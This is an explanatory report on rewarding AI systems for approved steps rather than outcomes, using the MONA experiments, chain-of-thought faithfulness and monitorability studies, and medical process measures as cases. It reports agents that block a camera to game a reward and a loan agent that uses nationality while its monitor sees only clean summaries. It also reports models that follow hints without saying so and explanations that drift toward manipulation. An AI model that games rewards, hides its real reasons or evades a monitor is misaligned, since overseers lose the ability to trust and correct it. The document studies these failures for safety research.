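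An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers let agents plan further ahead, blocking the camera became more common. They also started one agent with a policy of always blocking the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This is evidence that the method changes the agent's incentives and does not merely keep it from discovering the cheat. But the approval in this experiment came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, with random errors added in some runs. The experiment therefore shows that agents follow good approval but leaves open whether an overseer can supply it.

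Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment with two agents bidding in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried various ways to collude but never settled on one, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### Loan decisions under a rule

The loan experiment most closely resembles the decisions that banks and hospitals make, because the agent could raise its score by breaking a rule about how to decide. Farquhar and colleagues generated applications for a $5,000 loan, listing each applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, income and expenses. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of the labels at random. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Nationality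 therefore predicted every label, while comparing income with expenses predicted only 70% of them.

The rule was that nationality must not influence the decision. The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote a summary of the relevant facts. A second model, the monitor, rated the summary from 0 to 10 for mentions of or allusions to nationality, and the agent lost up to one point depending on the rating. The agent then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own summary. It gained a point if the decision matched the label and lost a point if it did not.

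An agent that followed the rule could do no better than compare income with expenses, which earns

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

points on average. An agent that relied on nationality could earn 1 point every time. The researchers preferred the lower score, because the decisions behind it were fairer.

The researchers trained each kind of agent five times. To find out what caused the decisions, they then changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the label that counted as correct. The score of an agent that relied entirely on nationality would drop from 1 to −1, while that of an agent that used only income and expenses would stay at 0.4.

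| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Score for loan decisions | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Monitor's penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Score after changing only nationality | Much lower | About the same |

The ordinary agent had broken the rule, and the monitor did not detect it. Its training rewarded each summary for the correct decision that followed, which reinforced whatever summaries led to more correct decisions. Under MONA, the reward for a summary came only from the monitor's rating, so training gave the agent no incentive to write anything but a neutral one. The agent then learned to make the best decision it could from that summary.

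A bank would have trouble spotting this. Farquhar and colleagues knew that a score above 0.4 was suspicious because they had made the data, but a bank does not know how well the best rule-following system would do. Given two systems with equally clean monitoring records, it would probably choose the one that made better predictions. The test of changing only nationality would still expose the problem if somebody thought to run it, but it would be harder to run for a fact that is correlated with others, such as an applicant's neighbourhood.

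In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of the summary and used it to decide. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The loan results are therefore good evidence that a clean monitoring record does not prove compliance, but weaker evidence for the researchers' broader warning that training against a monitor teaches agents to evade it.

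### When approval draws on results

The gaming came back when Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from simulated outcomes. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had the copy decide on the loan, and used that decision's score as the approval. The model was still trained to optimize only one step ahead, but changing the applicant's nationality once again changed the decisions. The model could now raise its reward by writing summaries that influenced the fixed copy.

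If approval must not depend on results, developers can't score each step by how often sampled continuations from it succeed, which is one of the least expensive ways to label steps.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis for approval | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer finish the task in person | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
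| Whether the step looks useful, if the agent will do the rest | The agent may make a poor step look useful |
| A forecast by a prediction market or research team | Forecasters may foresee a high score without saying that it comes from cheating |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a cheat |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any cheat that works in the simulator earns approval |
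| The real result | Training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, since people can often judge a plan they could not have devised. Their main experiments used this kind of approval.

### Replacing the overseer with a trained model

People cannot rate every step of a long training run, so in practice a model would have to learn to predict their approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid with the boxes. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, without repeating the training. In those data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

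Heath then trained simple models to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval signal. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it mostly failed at the task, behaving as intended only 11.9% of the time.

That is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that can barely push one box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat by pushing in two. Most configurations also had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or a cheating one. The learned approval also depended on examples of cheating that somebody could identify, whereas much of MONA's appeal is that the overseer does not need to recognise cheating.

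### Fooling the overseer

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, for example, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. A chatbot can likewise flatter its users within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues respond that people usually find such cheating easier to detect than multi-step cheating, and that developers should make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. A doctor can probably judge a request for one blood test, but a complete treatment plan submitted as one step leaves more room to hide a mistake.

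Gaming is harder to prevent when a system explains the steps it proposes. Overseers will often want these explanations, but rewarding the system for approval then also rewards it for being persuasive. Byrnes expects training to make the explanations more elaborate and gradually turn them into manipulation, or into false statements where the auditors cannot check them.

According to Byrnes, Karnofsky's answer is that making a proposal look better than it is does not lead to AI systems escaping human control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree. That answer suits Karnofsky's purpose of preventing a catastrophe, but it is less reassuring for a hospital, where an overstated case for waiting could harm a patient even though the system remains under control.

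*RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer, which might make the raters harder to flatter. Farquhar and colleagues object that this brings results back into the reward. They would rather deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers AI tools that help them find faults.

### Plans that no overseer recognises

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that leading players took for a blunder but that proved to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. That would be a real drawback in Go, where winning is exactly what the designers want. But when results are measured badly, a baffling plan with a high score may be a discovery or may only exploit the faulty measurement, and an overseer may be unable to tell which.

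Approval does not limit a system to copying people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if an overseer can predict how well an expert would do after each possible action, an agent trained on those predictions will do at least as well as the expert on average. The agent picks the action that would leave the expert best placed, while an imitator repeats whatever the expert would have done. If the overseer had perfect foresight, the agent's policy would be optimal. Real overseers predict less accurately, so a hospital should not assume it would get these results.

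Byrnes thinks approving steps in advance would severely limit very capable systems, perhaps so much that they could do nothing important. One reason is that an auditor who looks at a single step lacks the context of the whole project. Suppose a system designing an aircraft proposes to email a supplier about the temperature used to treat its bolts. To reward this step properly, the auditor must recognize it as the one helpful email among thousands of similar ones, which could require redoing much of the design work.

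Auditors also have difficulty judging a system's requests for information. Byrnes imagines a system that says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor cannot see whether the system is really unsure. Training can therefore reward only requests that look useful to the auditor, which may not be the ones that would resolve the system's uncertainty.

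This objection applies to any objective that rewards asking for evidence, but how serious it is depends on the task. In a suspected case of sepsis, the doctor and the system have largely the same record, so the doctor can work out whether a lactate result might change the treatment. The objection is much more serious when a system has spent weeks on a project and learned things its auditor has not.

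Byrnes's estimate of how much capability is lost also assumes that future AI will learn by reinforcement in roughly the way a human brain does. He warns that the argument may not carry over to language models, and allows that today there could be no loss, or even a gain. The experiments are consistent with this, since the MONA agent wrote better programs, and in the loan task it lost only the points that came from breaking the rule.

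### Thinking between steps

Approving steps in advance leaves the reasoning behind each step largely unsupervised. Byrnes points out that if a system deliberates for hours before it proposes an action, training rewards whatever reasoning leads to a well-rated proposal, including planning, inventing new strategies and predicting how the auditor will react. A system with its own long-term aims could use the same skills against the auditor.

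Byrnes also explains how such aims could arise even though training never rewards them. The auditor cares about the future, so a system needs expectations about the future to predict what the auditor will approve. Caring about certain future events might then help the system earn approval, and training would accidentally strengthen that concern. Training would correct the system if it ever gave up approval now for something later, but not while the accidental aim and the approval favor the same actions. They might favor different actions only once the system has an opportunity that never arose in training, and by then a correction could come too late.

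Karnofsky replies, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that this seems noticeably less likely than the ordinary danger of rewarding a system for results it obtained by unintended means. Byrnes accepts that approving steps in advance addresses the ordinary danger. They disagree about how much danger remains, which none of the MONA experiments was designed to measure. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that a model may cheat in a way their training does not encourage, because of a character it acquired earlier.

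Limiting how much a system can think before each visible step would reduce the risk, so Ought recommends keeping hidden computation small. Byrnes agrees that this would help, but doubts that a system limited this way could do much useful work. People could also read the system's written reasoning, but this helps only if that reasoning reflects what caused the decision.

### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the AI systems of early 2025 with MONA, because those systems were weak enough, and their uses limited enough, that developers could usually notice cheating and correct the reward. They recommended trying better monitoring first, but expect the case for MONA to strengthen as systems become more capable, particularly once a system might be able to copy itself, because developers should then assume that some cheating will go unnoticed.

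They make an exception when a rule matters so much that even rare, disguised violations are unacceptable and developers do not trust the monitor to catch them all. Such rules could include a ban on using nationality in loan decisions, or a ban on using a patient's insurance status to decide who gets an intensive care bed. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

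Developers can also choose a middle ground, where training counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and uses approval for everything after that. In the grid experiment, counting rewards over more steps tended to improve performance but made cheating more common. When the cheat needed more boxes to block the camera, training could safely count rewards over more steps. The right number therefore depends on how many steps the shortest harmful plan would take. Developers will rarely know this, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a cautious estimate.

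## How can anyone check that a system followed the process?

Nobody can yet reliably read a large model's reasons from its internal workings. Auditors have to infer them from the log of its actions, its written reasoning, the grades that this reasoning earns, and experiments that change the input to see whether the decision changes. Logs show what a system did but not why. Written reasoning may be untrue, and most grading schemes score only the writing. Changing the input gives the best evidence about causes, although the results are easy to misread. None of these methods can establish when a system should have escalated a case.

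### What a log can show

Suppose a hospital's log shows that the careful system requested a lactate test at 14:10, received a normal result at 14:50, stated an 8% chance of sepsis at 14:51 and called the doctor at 14:52. If the hospital's own software writes the log, the system can't improve the record by describing its work well. So anyone who reads the log can check whether the system obeyed a rule such as "do not give a probability before the lactate result is back".

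A log can't show that a test result affected the system's estimate. A system that had already settled on a probability of 8% from the patient's age and temperature would leave the same entries. Recording the probability before and after each result would help. If it hardly changes over hundreds of patients, whether their lactate is high or normal, the system is requesting the lactate test without using it.

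Counts of actions are also hard to interpret on their own. A system that escalates 5% of its cases may be skilled or reckless, or it may have easy patients. Giving several systems identical cases at least rules out the last explanation.

### Three models in 200 identical situations

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) used 50 patients from DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset for testing diagnosis. They showed models each patient at four stages, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed, which made 200 situations. In each, a model could decide on a diagnosis from a fixed list, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer to a clinician.

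The prompt did not state what percentage of the evidence was missing, how many items were hidden or whether any were still hidden. A model saw the available questions only after it had chosen to ask. It then picked one, received the answer from the patient's record, and had to decide or defer. Without this blinding, a model could have asked whenever questions were listed and decided whenever the list was empty, regardless of the evidence about the patient.

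| Model | Decided | Asked | Deferred | Asked when nothing was left (50 situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% | 2% |

The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations, and in 17 each chose a different one. Even when they saw all the evidence, they disagreed on 37 of the 50 cases. Some of this disagreement may come from the settings, because Yang and Wu ran the GPT model with its reasoning switched off and left the other two at their defaults.

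Qwen requested more evidence in half of the complete cases, where none was left to give. These requests may have been reasonable, because the blinding hid the fact that the record was complete, and a doctor with a real patient can nearly always find another question. Its request rate fell as evidence accumulated, from 80% at the first stage to 50% at the last. The log is not enough to tell whether the remaining requests reflected caution or indecision.

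Yang and Wu therefore tested whether Qwen chose good questions. For each of its 105 requests that the record could answer, they compared what happened after Qwen's question with what happened after one drawn at random from the same list.

| After one more answer | Qwen's question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Made a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Made a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

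Qwen was more willing to decide after its own questions than after randomly chosen ones, though even that difference is statistically borderline, and there is no good evidence that it was more often right. In 24 of the 105 pairs, the random draw picked the same question. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better result 16 times, a worse one 16 times and an equally good one 49 times. The sample is small, and each question was compared with only one random draw, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. But an objective that counted a question as useful whenever the system went on to decide would have rewarded Qwen for becoming more confident.

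### No answer key for escalation

Yang and Wu could mark diagnoses right or wrong but not deferrals, because DDXPlus lists each patient's disease but not whether a system with half the evidence should have decided, asked or deferred. The dataset's creators could not add that label from facts about the patient alone. Under the escalation formula, the right action also depends on the doctor's accuracy, the cost of a referral and the harm of a mistake.

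Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same 200 situations with only two options, deciding or abstaining. We can compare the two versions using the values from the earlier escalation example, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 4 and the doctor is right 95% of the time. Each case without a diagnosis goes to the doctor and earns 0.75 points on average, minus any charge for the doctor's time.

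| Qwen's options | Correct | Wrong | No diagnosis | Total, 0.25 charged per referral | Total, referrals free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 | 8.5 | 24.25 |
| Decide, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 | 4 | 27 |

The version with two options is better if each referral carries a small penalty, but the version with three options is better if there is no penalty. The patients, the evidence and Qwen's answers are the same in both calculations, so no one could tell from labels on the patients which version escalated correctly.

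The third option also redistributed the errors more than it reduced them. Of the 32 wrong diagnoses that Qwen made with two options, 14 became correct diagnoses or deferrals when it had three. But Qwen also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses. In cases where Qwen had all the evidence, its rate of wrong diagnoses fell from 18% to 4%, but half of those cases ended with a request nobody could answer.

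Any objective that rewards correct escalation needs a standard for what counts as correct. Developers can assume a level of accuracy for the doctor and a penalty for each referral, but then the system learns when to escalate under assumptions that may not match any real hospital. They can ask doctors which cases they would have wanted to receive, but a doctor may welcome a referral on a quiet afternoon that they would resent at three in the morning. Or they can judge escalations by how patients fare after the handover, but this rewards outcomes again, and it doesn't show what the system would have decided unless the system recorded a provisional answer before the doctor took over.

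Yang and Wu avoid the problem by treating a deferral as the absence of a decision, neither right nor wrong. That is reasonable in an experiment, but anyone designing a training objective has to choose a value for every deferral, even if that value is zero.

### Earning points with wording

Graders can assess a whole consultation with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used one to grade 15 language models on simulated consultations. The model under test played the doctor and had up to 15 turns to question a simulated patient, order tests and give a diagnosis. Five other models then graded the transcript under seven headings worth 100 points in total. For each heading, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest grades and averaged the other three.

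Ten of the points were for handling uncertainty:

| Points | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| 10 | The source of the doubt, a specific plan for resolving it, and a record of telling the patient about the risks |
| 7 | Some doubt and a follow-up plan, but no details |
| 5–6 | Only vague terms such as "observe" |
| 3–4 | Absolute statements that conceal doubt |
| 0–2 | No mention of doubt, or false reassurance |

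GPT-5-mini scored highest under this heading, with an average of 4.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest total score and diagnosed 73% of patients correctly, averaged 2.7. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident. That may well be true, but the models could express uncertainty only in the notes they wrote before each action. Their instructions required the diagnosis to be "a single, specific disease name", and the consultation ended as soon as they gave one.

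A model could earn most of these points with a standard paragraph. For a suspected infection, it might write that the diagnosis is provisional because the culture is not back, that staff should repeat the lactate test in six hours and order a scan if the level has risen, and that the patient understands the risk of waiting. The paragraph would deserve about the same grade whether the model's chance of being right was 55% or 99%. Nor would anyone hold the model to its plan, since the consultation is over and nobody will repeat the test.

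DeepSeek-V3 came sixth with 63.9 points, including 2.6 for uncertainty. Full marks for uncertainty would have raised its total to 71.3, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 70.0. It would be harder to score well under a proper scoring rule by repeating a standard paragraph about uncertainty, because such a rule rewards distinguishing between patients.

The rubric also partly rewards the outcome, since thirty points are for a correct diagnosis. The graders saw the right answer while they marked everything else. Baron and Hershey's experiment suggests that knowing the outcome can bias how people judge the decision itself, and there is no obvious reason to expect models to avoid this bias.

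*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed rubrics of this kind and found that they all score the reasoning a response expresses, which may not be what produced the answer. Hospital quality measures that count documented actions have a similar weakness. Many of the older rubrics come from medical schools, where teachers could usually assume that a student's explanation was sincere.

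Covering the right topics doesn't guarantee a good answer. In one study that Jiang and colleagues cite, models covered more than two-thirds of the items on experts' checklists, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. In another, models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest capping the total score whenever a response omits something critical. A thorough family history would then not make up for failing to mention that the patient's blood pressure was collapsing.

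Du and colleagues tested whether models preserved the level of certainty in 1,200 clinical documents, where annotators had rated each finding on a five-level scale. The models preserved the level less than half the time, turning "possible" findings into definite ones and definite findings into vague ones. Because the right level varies between findings, a model would lower its score by adding a standard caveat to all of them. However, the test measures how accurately a model reports somebody else's uncertainty, and a model could do that well while misjudging its own.

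The graders need checking too. Tang and colleagues report correlations of 0.80 to 0.87 between the model graders and three human experts, which is encouraging but does not show that they gave the same marks. A grader that awarded everyone two points too many would correlate perfectly. Simple agreement can mislead as well. If two graders each pass 90% of responses at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

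$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so two random graders have a kappa of zero. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 models used as graders, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

### Hints that models follow without saying so

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding something that could change its answer and checking whether the reasoning includes it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should include the hint as a reason.

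Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9%. The rate depended a good deal on the hint and had little to do with the size of the model.

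| Hint in favour of a wrong answer | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question mark this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages also depend on the grading method. The average was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 graded the reasoning, but 82.6% with a combination of keyword search and three other models. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion, which is closer to what faithfulness means. A model that mentions the professor but then claims to have worked out the answer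 independently would pass the keyword search and fail Claude's test.

Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the higher rate should not be read as progress.

Users may see less than the graders did. In a rougher count based on keywords, the private reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the information. The omission isn't necessarily concealment, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. But a doctor who reads only the answer will still miss the hint's influence.

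Medical questions give similar results. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 questions from medical licensing exams. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but still usually followed it. A model might reasonably take such a blunt hint as an instruction from the user, which could excuse following it but not leaving it out of the explanation.

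A model's use of a hint may be hardest to detect when the hint is helpful. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. For a sepsis model reading a patient's record, a doctor's order for blood cultures is a helpful hint because it usually points to the right answer. If language models treat such orders the way DeepSeek-R1 treated helpful hints, their explanations would cite the fever and heart rate but omit the order that determined the answer.

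### Deleting a stated reason

Researchers can also remove a fact that the model cited in its explanation and ask the question again. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test with six models and 150 exam questions, in which removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

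The test can't establish that 80% or 90% of the stated reasons played no part in the decision. As Jiang and colleagues point out, removing one step does not distinguish a step that the model never used from one that the remaining evidence could replace. Suppose a system recommends antibiotics when it estimates the chance of sepsis at above 17%, and its estimate for a patient with a normal lactate and a normal blood count is 8%. Without the lactate the estimate rises to 12%, and without the blood count it rises to 13%. Neither deletion changes the recommendation, so the test would count both results as unused. If both were removed, the estimate might be 20% and the system would recommend antibiotics.

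Redundant evidence may also explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Removing a concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. An easy question usually contains several clues to the answer, so a model can still get it right after losing one. When a model is close to evenly split between two options, almost any edit may change its answer. Bolla and colleagues suggest instead that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Redundancy is the simpler explanation, and it fits their other results, because deletions had the least effect on easy questions and on questions where the model gave the same answer every time.

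In their worked example, the researchers count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a cause of the answer because the answer changed when they removed the term. The term is not in the case as printed and appears to be the model's own inference, so it is unclear what they removed. Some of the changes in the answer may have been random variation between runs.

In tests by Afolabi and colleagues, average accuracy fell by one to five percentage points after deletions, so the deletions broke more answers than they repaired. Afolabi and colleagues report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, which would be strong evidence against the stated reasons, but they calculated the repair rate only from questions the model had first got wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had got only eight wrong.

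A better experiment changes a fact for which the right response is known. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, which has 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases. The cases in each pair differ in one clinical detail that changes the correct diagnosis, so a model that gives the same diagnosis for both has ignored that detail. The opposite test changes something that should make no difference, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality in the loan experiment. In both tests, recording the probability as well as the decision would detect the shift from 8% to 12% that the deletion test misses.

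Auditors can check a small enough model without sampling. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) uses a formal method to find a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other inputs take. If "a doctor has ordered blood cultures" were enough to guarantee a sepsis alert, auditors would have proof that the model could raise the alert on the doctor's suspicion alone. A decision can have several such sets. The paper's strict standard requires all of them to contain the signs that doctors consider decisive, while a looser one requires this of at least one. Sonna and Grastien applied the method to classifiers with at most 13 yes-or-no inputs, which are far simpler than a language model reading a patient's notes.

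### Reading the reasoning to catch problems

An overseer may not need a complete and faithful account of how a system reached its decision. Reasoning is monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to predict or detect behaviour that matters. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that reasoning can give a monitor useful evidence even when it does not faithfully explain the answer. If a model writes "the bed manager wants fewer admissions" and then recommends sending a patient home, a monitor has good reason to look at the case, even if that thought did not affect the recommendation.

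Guan and colleagues introduced a set of tests in 2025 that later studies have adopted. In one type, researchers change the input and see whether a monitor can find evidence in the reasoning that the change influenced the model. In a second type, the monitor looks for the steps needed to reach a correct answer. In the third, it predicts a property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task that could not be solved honestly. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used six of these tests on 12 models. The monitor received the reasoning and some context but not the final answer, which could have revealed what the model had done.

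A monitor could catch every problem by flagging everything, so its score must account for false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the share of problem cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of the problem cases and 20% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that scores 0.72 could still create a lot of review work. If 100 of 10,000 recommendations broke a rule, this monitor would flag 90 of them, along with 1,980 that broke no rule.

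*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler approach, in which a language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models received high ratings on difficult benchmarks. The ratings describe how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say this method does not replace tests against models that are trying to evade a monitor. A model could also write a clear and complete argument for a conclusion it had reached in some other way.

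These good results may not last. Emmons and colleagues warn that changes in training or model design could make reasoning harder to monitor. Penalizing bad reasoning during training can hide it instead of removing it. Chen and colleagues' experiments are also a reason for caution about rewarding outcomes alone. According to Young, when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

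### What to record for a sepsis alert

A sepsis alert is easier to audit than most uses of AI because the hospital already records the inputs, the score and much of the response. The hospital would need to keep the following for each case:

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The patient's data as they stood at each score, including missing tests and orders that doctors had already placed | Whether the system was repeating a doctor's suspicion or treating a missing test as a normal one |
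| The probability before and after each new result | Whether the results affected the estimate |
| The action, the alert threshold and the version of the model | Whether the system followed the hospital's rules |
| A provisional answer whenever the system escalates | Whether the doctor did better than the system would have done |
| The message, who received it, when they responded and what they did | Whether the handover reached someone who could act on it |
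| The eventual diagnosis and how doctors established it | Whether the stated probabilities were accurate |

The hospital should also have doctors review a random sample of patients for whom the system raised no alert, to catch cases of sepsis that nobody tested for. About 300 patients would be a reasonable start. If 1% of all patients without alerts had missed sepsis, a sample of that size would have only about a 5% chance of including none of them. Reviewers would have to examine each patient's full record, and they may be unable to tell whether some untested patients had sepsis.

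A separate group of doctors could judge whether the system should have asked for a test or escalated. They should be told what was known at the time, including how busy the ward was, but not what the system did or how the patient fared. At least two should judge each case independently. Where they disagree, the audit should record the disagreement instead of forcing a verdict, because there is no authoritative answer to check against. A system that escalates half of the disputed cases may be behaving sensibly. If it fails to escalate patients whom every reviewer would have wanted to see, the hospital has a problem it can act on.

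Auditors can rerun stored cases with one fact changed. For example, they can delete the doctor's order for cultures, mark a normal lactate as missing, or change the patient's insurance status, and record how far the system's probability estimate moves. Running each unchanged case several times first would show how much the estimate varies by chance. Auditors can use the system's written explanation to choose what to change. If the explanation is "normal lactate, hence 8%", they can enter a high lactate and see whether the estimate stays at 8%.

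## What happens to process measures in medicine once they carry rewards?

A process measure in medicine records whether staff took a recommended action, rather than how the patient fared. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, has published hospitals' scores on these measures for about two decades and now bases part of its payments on them. Hospitals have tended to do more of the actions Medicare measures, but there is little good evidence that patients live longer as a result. One measure, a deadline for treating pneumonia, seems to have made doctors' diagnoses worse.

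### Structure, process and outcome

In a 1966 article, the physician Avedis Donabedian distinguished three kinds of health care quality measure. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), still uses them. Structural measures describe a hospital's capacity, such as its ratio of staff to patients. Process measures describe what staff do for patients, and outcome measures describe what happens to patients' health.

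Process measures appealed to regulators because staff can record an action on the day they take it, and because the measures need less adjustment for how ill patients were. A hospital that admits sicker people will have more deaths, but it can still order the right tests for all of them.

Process measures can also reveal differences between hospitals using far fewer patient records than outcome measures require. Suppose omitting a step raises a patient's risk of death from 10% to 12%, and one hospital takes the step for 90% of its patients and another for 60%. Their death rates would be 10.2% and 10.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the hospitals, an inspector would need about 30 records from each if comparing how often they took the step, but about 41,000 if comparing deaths.

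That advantage is useful only if the step prevents deaths. In a 1988 passage quoted by Healthcare Economist, Donabedian warned that assessments of technical care are "bounded by the strengths and weaknesses of our clinical science". He also saw the limits of outcomes, which reflect everything that contributed to a patient's recovery, including the patient's own efforts. A bad result therefore does not show what went wrong until somebody examines the process.

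### Antibiotics within four hours

In 2004, Medicare shortened its standard for giving pneumonia patients their first antibiotics from eight hours after arrival to four. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the evidence for the four-hour standard was past records in which faster treatment was associated with slightly fewer deaths. The measure covered patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia, even if doctors had not diagnosed it on admission. Many hospitals aimed to meet the standard for 90% of these patients.

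Suppose a patient has waited almost four hours and has a 30% chance of pneumonia. If the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient has pneumonia, the hospital meets the standard. If the problem turns out to be heart failure, the patient drops out of the measure, so the needless antibiotics don't affect the score. Waiting for another test can only lower the score. The measure therefore rewarded doctors for treating anyone who might have pneumonia.

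In the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Door to Antibiotics Time in Pneumonia* (2008), Robert Wachter, a hospital physician, described how the antibiotic deadline affected emergency departments. Doctors used to keep investigating an uncertain case until the diagnosis became clear, but the deadline gave them a strong reason to treat before they knew. Wachter thought the specialists on the committee had overlooked this because they usually saw patients whose pneumonia was already obvious.

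Two studies found that diagnoses became less reliable. National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3671* cites one from 2007. Among patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis, the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9% after the four-hour recommendation. The other study compared 255 patients from the six months before the change at a community hospital with 293 from the six months after it. American Medical News (2008) reported that doctors had become 39% more likely to misdiagnose pneumonia. Both studies were before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

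Unnecessary antibiotics can harm patients directly. American Medical News reported that researchers had linked antibiotic overuse under the measure to a severe outbreak at a small rural hospital of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment.

Medicare and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, responded by extending the limit to six hours, and Medicare later dropped the measure. Wachter noted that six hours had no better evidence behind it but should do less harm. He also suggested treating all scores from, say, 80% to 100% as equally good. Hospitals would then have less reason to rush the last few patients, who are likely to have the least certain diagnoses.

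### What SEP-1 requires

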